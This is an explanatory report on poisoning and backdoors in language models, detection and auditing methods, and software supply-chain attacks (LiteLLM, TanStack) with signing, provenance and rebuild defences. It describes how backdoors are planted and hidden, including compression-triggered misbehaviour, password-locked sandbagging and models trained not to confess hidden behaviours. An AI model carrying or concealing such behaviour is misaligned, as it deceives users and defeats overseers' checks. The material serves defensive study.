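Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data.

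Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger string and then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. This behaviour is harmless and easy to measure.

The attack worked on models of every size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no noticeable difference. For a 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

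When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, they again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

The study makes poisoning look much more practical, but the researchers put the poisoned documents straight into the training data. An attacker on the open web would have to get such documents past the developer's selection and filtering. Larger models or more complicated behaviours might also need more documents.

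Ordinary safety training may not remove a backdoor. The best-known evidence is Anthropic's 2024 "Sleeper Agents" work, in which models misbehaved only when a trigger was present. A range of safety training methods failed to remove those backdoors, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026).

### Thompson's compiler

Ordinary software has had a similar problem for decades. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described it in a 1984 lecture. A compiler is a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. Thompson explained how to alter a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it translated the login program. The altered compiler also recognised its own source code and inserted both changes into any new copy of itself. He could then delete the malicious lines from the source. Anyone who read the source code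 of either program would find nothing wrong, but the programs they built from it would still have the backdoor.

Training plays much the same role as Thompson's compiler. A developer could publish clean training code and still release weights with a backdoor. Outsiders could not check for this by repeating the training, because they would get a different file even if there were no backdoor.

People who download a model have one advantage over the source-code readers in Thompson's example, who were looking at the wrong file. The downloaded weights are the ones the model will use, so anyone looking for a backdoor in the weights has the right file to inspect.

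### What the undetectability theorems prove

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues ask whether a hidden behaviour can always be found, even in principle. They imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The model does well on the bank's tests, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested.

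They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. "Efficient" means, roughly, that the running time stays manageable as the model grows. They prove separate results for a bank that can only query the model and for one that has the weights.

The result for queries applies to any model. The attacker adds a small circuit that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature on the rest, and overrides the model's answer if it is. Only someone with the key can produce a valid signature, so the bank's tests will practically never include one. The proof assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. The circuit is not designed to be hidden from someone who reads the weights, but even that person could not find an input that triggers it.

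The result for a bank that has all the weights, and the training data too, covers much simpler models. One of them is a network with a single hidden layer, which makes its yes-or-no decision by computing

sign( Σ *wᵢ* · cos(2π(*gᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*)) )

Here *x* is the input, and the *gᵢ* and *bᵢ* are random and stay fixed, so training sets only the *wᵢ*. A dishonest trainer chooses a secret vector *s* and draws each *gᵢ* so that *gᵢ* · *s* is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding *s* to the input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn. This reverses the sign of each cosine and therefore of the whole sum, which reverses the decision.

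The *gᵢ* look like ordinary random numbers to anyone without *s*. Telling the difference is at least as hard as solving certain lattice problems, which also underlie much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. A second construction, for another kind of one-layer network, relies on the difficulty of a statistical problem called sparse PCA.

Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. It shows that a trainer with full control can hide a backdoor in certain networks, but not that every real backdoor is undetectable or that poisoning a dataset would produce a well-hidden one. The construction depends on a layer that stays random, whereas developers of language models train nearly all of the weights.

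Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that a person without the key to the lattice-based backdoor can manipulate the model even more effectively than its creator can with the key. Their own construction gives the creator an advantage over people without the key, and it works for networks with many layers. Even a detector with unlimited computing power would do little better than guessing. If the first layer compresses *n* input numbers into *m*, the detector's advantage over guessing is at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors.

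Their theorem still requires a random first layer that training never changes, and it limits how much the later layers can stretch or shrink differences between inputs. The backdoor is also unusual because it lets the creator change an input substantially while the output stays almost the same, which could help someone get a forbidden image past a filter. For modern, normally trained networks, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) conjectures that no practical test would find a well-chosen backdoor, but acknowledges that the 2022 proofs do not directly apply.

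Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a reason for optimism when attackers can only poison the training data. Suppose a model learns to recognise a trigger from an attacker's 1,000 examples, each labelled as containing the trigger or not. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the trigger rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's own training fails. In Kaneko's experiments on models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked for the attacker.

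But the defender needs those labelled examples, and a company that has just downloaded a model has none. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the randomness, as in the 2022 constructions.

### Models that misbehave only when compressed

A company can test a model thoroughly and still miss a backdoor if it tests a different version from the one it uses. Quantization rounds a model's weights, so many slightly different weights become identical. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) exploited this in the GGUF format.

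Researchers first fine-tuned a model to misbehave. They then estimated how far each weight could move without changing its rounded value, and trained the model to behave well again while keeping the weights within those ranges. The full-size model looked clean, but rounding its weights to compress it brought most of the bad behaviour back. An attacker can therefore publish only the full-size version, and an innocent volunteer may restore the bad behaviour by compressing it.

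For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers measured how much of the code that the model wrote was free of security flaws that an automated checker could detect:

| Version | Code without detected flaws |
|---|---|
| Original model, full size | 71.5% |
| Attacked model, full size | 99.9% |
| Attacked model, compressed to about 4 bits per weight | 20.0% |

A company that compared the full-size models would have preferred the attacked one. Compressing it barely changed its general knowledge scores, so an ordinary quality check would not have raised suspicion either. In another test, the compressed model mentioned McDonald's in 86.9% of its answers, compared with 0.6% for the full-size version.

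A fairly simple precaution is to test the exact file that will be used. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) reports that this would have exposed the behaviour in all its experiments. Because compression is the trigger, the tester doesn't have to guess a secret phrase. Egashira and colleagues also found that adding a little random noise to the weights restored the original level of code security, but the right amount differed between models, and too much made them worse. *ReQOR* (2026) proposes using the full-size model as a reference for repairing the compressed one.

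Compression can also interfere with detectors for ordinary backdoors. In image-recognition tests, *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) found that 8-bit compression cut the defences' combined detection rate from 20% to 0%, while the backdoors worked more than 99% of the time. In some attacks, the backdoor becomes active only when the user fine-tunes the model, so a test of the downloaded file would come too early.

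### Searching for the trigger

Most detection research tries to find the trigger without knowing what it is. A trigger can be several tokens long, and models have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens or more, so trying every phrase is impractical. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that narrows the search. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. The scanner prompts the model with markers from its chat template, which can make the model repeat some of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner then splits this output into fragments and runs the model on them.

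A trigger fragment stands out because the model's attention focuses on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and the model's output becomes much more predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor.

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tried a method that runs no text through the suspect model. A script compares the suspect model's weights with the original model's and writes a one-page summary of the words that fine-tuning affected most. A language model then reads this summary and a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. In the main test, the backdoor made a small coding model send web requests to the wrong address. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes a detector that checks weights for signs of direct editing.

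These three methods have published results for both backdoored and clean models:

| Method | Backdoored models found | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Weight summary, read by a language model | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |
| Detector for edited weights | 32 of 35 | 3 of 31 |

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports the scanner's figures, which are for backdoors with a fixed output. Zero false alarms out of 13 is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 20%. The rate of 7 in 320 is much more precisely measured, but it would still produce around 220 false alarms for every 10,000 clean models. Another tool did far worse, labelling all 17 clean files suspicious in the development tests reported in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026).

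Success rates also depend heavily on the kind of backdoor. Microsoft says its scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and less well when a backdoor produces varied insecure code. Triggers that are topics rather than fixed phrases may be even harder to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 texts from a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter, and only one text was about Harry Potter at all.

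Bulut's weight summary missed all 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the web address and all 48 backdoors in LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that people often distribute instead of a whole fine-tuned model. A simpler check did better by running the original and fine-tuned models on six ordinary tasks and listing the words that the fine-tuned one had become more likely to write. Given that list but not the trigger, the language model found 46 of the 47 backdoors in the main test and 41 of the 48 in adapters.

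None of these tests measures how well a detector works against an attacker who knows its method. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) includes such a test. Its method measures how strongly fine-tuning changed a small model's response to each token in its vocabulary, and compares this with several clean fine-tuned versions of the same model. In all 14 backdoored models, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger. Khilar then added a training penalty for backdoors that the method would detect. The method then failed on every model, while the backdoors worked as well as before.

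Model size is another obstacle. According to Khilar, TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoor detection, concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models and "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". The models in Bulut's main test have 270 million weights, and the ones Microsoft scanned have at most 14 billion. Many models that companies want to use are much larger.

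### Interpretability and auditing games

Interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside a model as it runs, can detect a known backdoor very well. *LLM Forensics* (2026) broke models' internal activity into simpler features and used them to distinguish prompts containing the backdoor's trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the researchers already had the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find the situation that causes a known bad behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic cases.

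Auditing games are a more realistic test, because one team hides something in a model and another has to find it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the UK AI Security Institute ran with partners. The hiding team prepared five models. It made two of them do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had distracting quirks, such as using double negatives.

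The auditors had 160 person-hours and full access to the weights, but in the first phase they could not train the models. They classified only one of the five correctly, missing one of the two underperforming models and flagging all three harmless ones. After another 80 hours, with training allowed, they got two right, which is slightly worse than tossing a coin. However, training on a single correct answer restored the hidden ability in both underperforming models. Removing the behaviour was easier than proving it was there, because the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too.

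One game with five models is too small to give a reliable success rate. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and had up to ten guesses at what it was hiding. Using only ordinary chat, it made at least one correct guess in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many different openings, which the tested model continued as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot.

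Tools for examining the models' internals helped less. On the easier models, which were trained on documents describing the hidden behaviour, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On some harder models, the investigator did worse with them. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might make better use of the tools. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often the investigator would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

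### Do public weights help?

An outsider could not run most of these tests on a closed service, which is a fair argument for open weights. Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files, comparing a fine-tuned model with its original requires both sets of weights, and the best method in AuditBench would not work through a service that offers only chat. A downloaded file also stays the same, whereas the provider of a closed service can replace the model without telling anyone, as Cesarano and Monperrus note, so an old test result may no longer apply.

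The same openness helps attackers. They can run a public detector on their own backdoored model and keep adjusting the model until it passes. They can also fine-tune somebody else's well-known model and upload the altered version, which they could not do if the developer had not released the weights. The developer of a closed model can run all these tests privately, but outsiders have to trust the results it reports.

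It is not known whether anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used model. In all of the experiments above, researchers planted the backdoors themselves. The five malicious models that appeared on Hugging Face in November 2026 used poisoned templates and hidden programs rather than poisoned weights, perhaps because those methods are easier. That is mildly reassuring, but a lack of confirmed cases would be weak evidence that no widely used model has been poisoned, because detectors miss many kinds of backdoor and few people run them on large models.

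For now, where a model came from may matter more than any scan. A company that uses the developer's original weights avoids backdoors that others might add when fine-tuning or converting them, although the original weights could still contain a backdoor from poisoned training data.

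## What do signatures, provenance records and independent rebuilds prove?

A company that decides to use a developer's original weights, a gateway or any other component still has to confirm that it received what it chose. Hashes, signatures and build records can provide evidence of this, but each supports a fairly narrow claim that is easy to mistake for a broader one.

| Evidence | What it proves | Nearest claim it does not prove |
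|---|---|---|
| Hash | This file is identical to the one that somebody computed the hash from | The author released that file |
| Signature with a stored key | Somebody who controlled the key approved these bytes | The key's rightful owner approved them |
| Signature with a short-lived certificate | Somebody who could act as this person or program signed these bytes at about this time | That person, or the program's owner, meant to sign them |
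| Provenance record | This build system made the file and recorded this source | The build did what the maintainers intended |
| Signature on a model | The signer approved this exact set of files | A compressed copy comes from those files |
| Bill of materials | The producer listed these components | The list is complete and correct |
| Independent rebuild | The stated inputs produce exactly this file | The inputs are harmless |

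In 2026 attackers got malicious packages past several of these checks without breaking any of the cryptography.

### Hashes and stored keys

A hash is only as trustworthy as its source. If a web page offers both a file and its hash, an attacker who can replace the file can usually replace the hash too. Intruders breached Hugging Face in July 2026, so users benefit from a check that does not depend on the hub, such as a hash from the developer's own website.

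Hashes are most useful for ensuring that a component stays the same. A label such as `latest` refers to whatever the publisher currently offers, while a hash always refers to one particular file. When attackers compromised LiteLLM in October 2026, the labels `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` all pointed to a malicious version, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean summary of the incident. Anyone who requested an older version by its hash still got that version. But a user who had recorded the malicious version's hash would have kept getting the malware.

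A signature lets users check a file even if they do not trust the site that hosts it. The signer uses a private key to produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. An attacker who controls only the site cannot produce a valid signature. However, users have to know which public key is right. Projects also often keep the private key on a build machine for years, and a thief who copies it can sign any file with a signature that users cannot tell from the owner's.

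### March 2026: a stolen publishing token

The first LiteLLM compromise of the year began with a security scanner called Trivy. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that attackers redirected Trivy's version labels to a malicious release on 19 March. Five days later, LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy without specifying an exact version. The compromised scanner stole the token LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages.

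The attackers used the token to publish two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which were live for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* reports that the official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway, was unaffected because it pinned its dependencies to specific versions. LiteLLM also found no malicious code in the main branch of its source, so someone who had read all of the public source code would have found nothing wrong.

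Checking the hash would not have helped either, because PyPI's hashes matched the malicious files. A publishing token works like a password, so PyPI could tell only that the uploader had it. If LiteLLM's build system had normally signed its packages, and users had required that signature, the two malicious versions would have failed the check.

### Signing without a key to steal

Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source projects, avoids keeping a private key. It works in five steps:

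1. The signer, who may be a person or an automated build job, gets an identity token from a provider such as GitHub. The token is a short signed statement of who is asking.
2. The signer's software creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key to Sigstore with the token.
3. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to that identity for about ten minutes.
4. The software signs the file's hash and records the signature in a public log, which allows new entries but no deletions.
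5. The software throws the private key away.

A user can later check that the signature fits the file, that the certificate names the expected identity, and that the log entry dates from the minutes when the certificate was valid. Someone who breaks into the build machine a year later will not find a signing key. Maintainers can also use the log to spot signatures they did not make, provided somebody watches it. An entry in the log does not mean anyone has examined the file.

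PyPI offers a related arrangement called trusted publishing. It gives a particular build job on GitHub temporary permission to upload packages, so the project does not have to store a publishing token. Mozilla.ai, which makes a rival to LiteLLM, uses it too. A thief with a developer's account cannot upload a package directly, but may be able to change the build job that can, as happened to LiteLLM in October. Mozilla.ai's post *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that trusted publishing prevents anyone from using a compromised developer account to publish a malicious package.

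### October 2026: LiteLLM's own pipeline signed the malware

LiteLLM's *security townhall updates* announced plans for isolated build environments, short-lived credentials and release audits. Between March and October, the project also moved its release system into a separate repository, adopted trusted publishing and began signing its Docker images.

The attack still succeeded because of a key LiteLLM had exposed months earlier. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, explains that on 27 May somebody accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. LiteLLM quickly removed the file but never revoked the key.

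On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter that system and found a GitHub token. The agents needed a token to propose code changes, but this one belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full control of every repository. It also bypassed the extra login check that GitHub requires for sensitive actions. The attacker then ran build jobs that collected more secrets, including two engineers' tokens.

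The attacker next targeted the release system. An attempt to change it through the normal approval process failed because few people could approve changes there. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the protections and made the release system fetch its source code from a malicious repository. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, names that repository as Berri-AI/litellm, which differs from the real BerriAI/litellm by one hyphen.

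A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to release more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it. Wang notes that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the device requirement anyway.

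LiteLLM's real pipeline then built, signed and published the malicious version 1.107.0. It was on PyPI for about 1 hour 45 minutes, and the Docker images stayed up for about an hour longer. The malware ran whenever any Python program started on an affected machine, even one that did not use LiteLLM. It collected passwords, cloud credentials and the keys stored in the gateway.

Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the security company Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads. That figure includes automated copying, so the number of affected machines was probably lower. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could reach.

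Cornelißen writes that the packages' signature and apparent origin looked correct. The article relies on LiteLLM's first account, which the company later partly corrected, but LiteLLM has since confirmed that its own pipeline built, signed and published the release.

In November LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with Sigstore's short-lived certificates, so a future intruder could not steal a stored key. This would not have stopped the October attack, because the attacker used the pipeline to sign and did not need a copy of the key.

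### What a provenance record adds

A signature shows who approved a file, while a provenance record also shows how the file was built. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public specification for these records and the build systems that make them. A record lists the build system, source repository and settings used, and the build system signs it.

SLSA's levels describe how far users can rely on the build system. At Build Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the provenance record. An impostor who copies a package's name cannot produce a record from the real project's repository. At Level 3, the service must also isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing the signing credentials.

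The difference mattered on 11 May 2026, when attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building websites. SLSA's account of the attack describes three stages. TanStack had an automated test job that ran code from outsiders' proposed changes with the project's own permissions. An attacker proposed a change containing malicious code, and the job ran that code.

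That code then altered files in a shared cache, which saves later jobs from downloading the same packages again. When TanStack's release job loaded files from the cache, it also loaded the malicious code. The code read the job's identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish packages on npm, the main package index for JavaScript.

The malicious packages had valid provenance records, with the correct repository, build job and branch, because TanStack's release job had been running. But people other than TanStack's maintainers controlled the code inside that job.

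The attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some for AI. They included two Python packages, `mistralai` (Mistral's library for using its models) and `guardrails-ai` (which checks what models produce). LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service without using the library.

Some news reports described the TanStack records as Level 3. SLSA replies that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, and that a real Level 3 system would have blocked the attack. SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but its argument is sound. The attack depended on one build planting files in another's cache and on a build reaching the signing credentials, and the Level 3 rules forbid both.

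On GitHub, developers currently reach Level 3 by using a shared build job, so users must trust whoever controls that job. Level 3 also does not check that the source code or build instructions are harmless, so an isolated build system would still have followed the altered instructions in LiteLLM's October release.

SLSA describes provenance as a record of what happened and leaves users to decide whether that was good enough. It recommends that they require a particular build system and source repository rather than accept any valid record. This requirement would have made no difference with TanStack, where both were correct. It might have helped with LiteLLM if the record had included the repository the source really came from and the user's software had detected the extra hyphen.

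The Source Track, a newer part of the specification, covers evidence of how code entered a repository, including whether the project's protections were active and whether the change met its review requirements. A user who required this evidence would have had a better chance of rejecting the October release, since the attacker had switched protections off and brought in code from elsewhere. Checking this evidence for hundreds of dependencies takes a lot of work, so SLSA suggests that a trusted verifier could do the checks once and publish a signed summary for everyone else.

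Maintainers can also watch for unusual events, such as a failed job publishing a package. Both TanStack jobs that published malicious packages failed because a test had caught a problem, but the packages were already out. SLSA estimates that an alert for such events would have revealed the attack within minutes. Standard tools for checking provenance do not check whether the job succeeded.

Three simple checks would have had these results for the malicious packages:

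| Check | LiteLLM, March | TanStack, May | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file matches the hash in the package index | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The project's own release system produced its signature or provenance | No | Yes | Yes |
| The file matches a clean build of the public source | No | No | No |

Only comparing the package with a clean build would have exposed all three attacks.

### Rebuilding ordinary software

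In an independent rebuild, someone outside the project builds the software from the same source on their own machines and compares the result with the published file. SLSA points out that a poisoned cache in the original build system does not affect a rebuilder who works separately. Users can also install the rebuilder's copy instead of the published one.

The rebuilder must start from the source that users mean to trust. A rebuild from LiteLLM's official repository would have lacked the malicious files, but one from the attacker's repository might have matched the malicious release. Rebuilding also doesn't help if the official source itself contains malicious code.

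On the day of the October attack, the security company SafeDep made a similar comparison, checking the published source package against LiteLLM's public repository file by file (Singh, 2026, *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*). Five files differed from the closest public version. The important difference was an extra line in one of them, `data = "cook"`, which added the folder containing the malware to the finished package. The published source package did not include that folder.

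The comparison also shows why such checks are hard to automate, since a program that flagged every mismatch would have flagged legitimate releases too. The other four altered files had a harmless extra line that also appeared in LiteLLM's legitimate releases. The version label in the repository pointed to older code than the release contained, and that code gave its version number as 1.108.0.

With enough work, projects can make their builds reproducible, so that two builds from the same source give identical bytes. Debian, a Linux distribution maintained largely by volunteers, has spent about a decade doing this for its packages. More than 96% of the packages in one recent version pass its rebuild tests, which vary the conditions between builds. Much of the work involved removing harmless differences, such as the build time or the order in which files were listed. Debian also records details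 of the original build so that others can recreate it.

### Signing and listing the parts of a model

The same methods can protect a model's files. OpenSSF Model Signing, which can use Sigstore, produces one signature for a list of hashes covering every file in a model's release. This is better than signing only the weights, because the list can include the chat template and any loading scripts. Verification would fail if somebody changed a signed template on its way to the user, but it would still succeed if the developer had released a malicious template.

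A bill of materials lists the components of a piece of software. CycloneDX, a common format for these lists, has a version called ML-BOM that covers machine learning models and their parts. A company with an up-to-date list could have learned quickly in October whether it was running LiteLLM 1.107.0. Before anyone discovered the attack, though, the list would have shown nothing unusual. A signature on the list proves who supplied it, but outsiders may be unable to check some entries, such as the name of a training dataset.

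### Why a signature on the original does not cover the compressed copy

A developer's signature is less useful to people who download a volunteer's compressed copy of the model. Compression changes almost every byte of the weight file, so the copy has a different hash and the original signature does not apply to it.

The person who compressed the model can sign the new file. The signature proves who made the copy, but not that they made it from the developer's weights. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest person could sign a backdoored copy just as easily.

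To connect the two files, somebody has to repeat the compression and see whether it gives the same result. Liu and Tsai describe the process as

*Q* = *T*(*W*, *θ*, *C*, *M*; *E*)

Here *Q* is the compressed file and *T* is the compression program. *W* is the full-size weights, *θ* the recipe (how much to compress each part), *C* the calibration data, *M* the other contents such as the chat template, and *E* the environment (the program's version, how it was built and the type of processor). If the program always gives the same output for the same inputs, an outsider who has everything on the right-hand side can check *Q* by rebuilding it and comparing hashes.

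### None of 198 popular models

Liu and Tsai tested how often people publish enough information for this. In August 2026 they took the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two had no usable weight file. For one file in each of the other 198, they checked whether an outsider could get the full-size weights, the calibration data (if the publisher had used any), the version of the compression program and the build environment.

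None of the 198 passed. Up to 148 lacked only the record of the program's version and build environment, and the other 50 also lacked weights or calibration data. The researchers also searched the models' descriptions. Nineteen gave the version of llama.cpp, the software used for compression, but none gave the processor type, the compiler or its arithmetic settings.

The result of zero partly reflects the test's design. The GGUF format has no field for the build environment, so a file could pass only if a description supplied that information. The 0% is also not directly comparable with Debian's 96%. Debian's figure measures how many packages come out the same when rebuilt, while the model figure measures how many publishers disclosed everything the researchers required. People can sometimes rebuild a model by guessing the missing details.

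### Two missing details

Liu and Tsai tried this with four of the repositories, all from one prolific publisher. Each contained full-size weights, calibration data and two compressed files to reproduce, one at about 4 bits per weight and one at 8. They reproduced one of the eight files exactly using only the information in the descriptions. After they supplied two missing details, they reproduced seven of the eight on an x86 processor, the kind in most PCs and servers.

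One detail was the exact recipe. The descriptions named a standard setting, such as Q4_K_M, but for three of the models the publisher had kept some parts at higher precision than that setting normally would. The researchers could read these choices from the finished file. Using them to rebuild the file is not circular, because they specify only the precision of each part, not the weights themselves.

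The other detail concerned rounding. The compression program divides the weights into small blocks and stores each weight as a small whole number. Multiplying that number by a scale shared by the whole block gives roughly the original weight (some formats also subtract an offset). The program looks for the scale that causes the least error, and a tiny difference in arithmetic can change which scale it chooses.

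Some processors can multiply and add in one operation and round only once, while others round after each operation. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and computes 1.11 × 1.11 − 1.23. The product is 1.2321. If the computer rounds that to 1.23 before subtracting, the answer is 0. If it rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.0021. Such differences can lead two computers that are both working correctly to choose different scales and produce different files.

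One compiler setting makes the program round after each operation. In a separate experiment, the researchers tested four compression types with that setting, and each gave identical results on two kinds of processor. Any loss in the model's quality was too small to distinguish from chance. But the setting was not the default, and a proposal to fix the problem in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

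The only failure on x86 was the 4-bit version of the oldest model. Its publisher had used an older version of llama.cpp that is tailored more closely to the processor it is built on, and the researchers never found the combination that would reproduce the file. On Arm processors, used in phones and recent Macs, they reproduced only five of the eight files. Two of the extra failures came from blocks containing only zeros, which the two kinds of processor stored as different bytes with the same meaning.

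The sample is small and rather favourable, since all four repositories come from one publisher that discloses more than most. Still, the trial shows that some popular compressed models can be rebuilt exactly, and that publishers could make this much easier by recording a few more details.

### Could a rebuild that nearly matches be good enough?

If honest rebuilds can differ slightly, users might accept small differences. One draft standard for recording a model's history does this by setting an allowed error for each layer. Liu and Tsai's experiments suggest that this leaves too much room for an attacker.

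Researchers measured how much untampered copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights differed and set a detection threshold just above that level. An attacker could then make about two million small changes, just under 0.2% of the compressed weights they examined, without exceeding the threshold. Random changes of this size might do little harm, so the researchers also tried choosing them carefully. By slightly changing numbers associated with a single word, they got the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their three statistical checks detected the change. The same method failed to alter the model's answer to "two plus two equals".

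Checking a random sample of the file would also miss small changes. Each altered block has the same small chance of being in the sample, so the arithmetic is the same as for many users who each have a small chance of finding a flaw. If the attacker altered 1,000 blocks, checking 0.3% of the file would find at least one about 95% of the time. If the attacker altered only 10, the user would need to check about 26% of the file for the same chance, so it may be simpler to rebuild the whole file.

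Liu and Tsai therefore recommend exact rebuilds. The person who compresses a model would sign a list of everything used to do so, including hashes of the original weights and calibration data. Independent rebuilders would repeat the work and publish signed results in a public log, so that not every user has to repeat it. A company with enough memory and disk space can take the simpler route of downloading the developer's signed weights and compressing them itself.

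An exact rebuild would still reproduce any backdoor in the original weights, including one designed to appear only after compression. It would show that the publisher used the calibration data, but not that the data is harmless.

### Why training is harder to reproduce

Compressing a model is a fairly short calculation on an ordinary processor, but training one takes far more arithmetic, usually spread over many graphics chips. The chips may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so small differences can grow.

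Liu and Tsai ran into a similar problem with calibration data, which is much simpler to produce than a trained model. To make it, a publisher runs the finished model on a sample text and measures which weights matter most. The researchers repeated this for a model with 800 million weights, using the same text and software version. None of the 186 sets of measurements matched exactly, although the typical difference was only about 0.0055%. When they compressed the model with their own measurements, 141 of its 335 arrays of weights came out different. Publishers therefore need to release the calibration data itself, not only the text behind it.

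To repeat the training, an outsider would also need the training data, which is often unavailable, and enough computing power. Few organisations could afford to retrain a large model just to check a file.

The steps after training are easier to check. For one small model, Liu and Tsai converted the developer's published weights into a full-size GGUF file and got an exact match with the publisher's file. They could not reproduce the compressed 4-bit version of that model, but they did reproduce the compression step for other models. It should therefore sometimes be possible to trace a compressed file back to the developer's published weights.

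Liu and Tsai suggest that when nobody can repeat a calculation exactly, special hardware could sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. They propose this for compression methods that run on graphics chips, and a developer could in principle use it for training too. Users would then have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and the statement would still be valid if the training data contained poisoned documents.

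## Does openness make a safety claim checkable?

A company can confirm that a model file came from its developer, and sometimes that a compressed copy is an exact rebuild, but these checks don't show whether the developer's claims about the model are true. How much an outsider can check those claims depends on what the developer published along with the weights, although supporters of open models often say that anyone can check them.

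### Three degrees of openness

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) sorts releases into three classes. Class III, the lowest, requires the final weights, the model's architecture, and documents such as a technical report and test results. Class II adds the code for training, running and testing the model, and the test data. Class I adds the training data, the code that prepared it, and copies of the weights saved during training.

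| What the developer publishes | What an outsider can test | What the outsider still cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (Class III) | How the model responds to any request, and how it does on the outsider's own tests | Whether the developer's test was fair |
| Weights and code (Class II) | Also, whether the developer's own test gives the published score again | Whether the test questions were in the training data |
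| Weights, code and data (Class I) | Also, whether the data contains the test questions, or material the developer says it removed | Whether this code and data produced these exact weights |

Testing could miss a backdoor at any of these levels. White and colleagues acknowledge that a Class III release is not transparent enough to confirm everything its producer claims.

Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires developers to publish the weights, the complete training code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". That information includes a description of all the training data and a list of where to get whatever is public or for sale. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* lists "all legally shareable data" as a required component, which goes a little further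 than the definition's own text.

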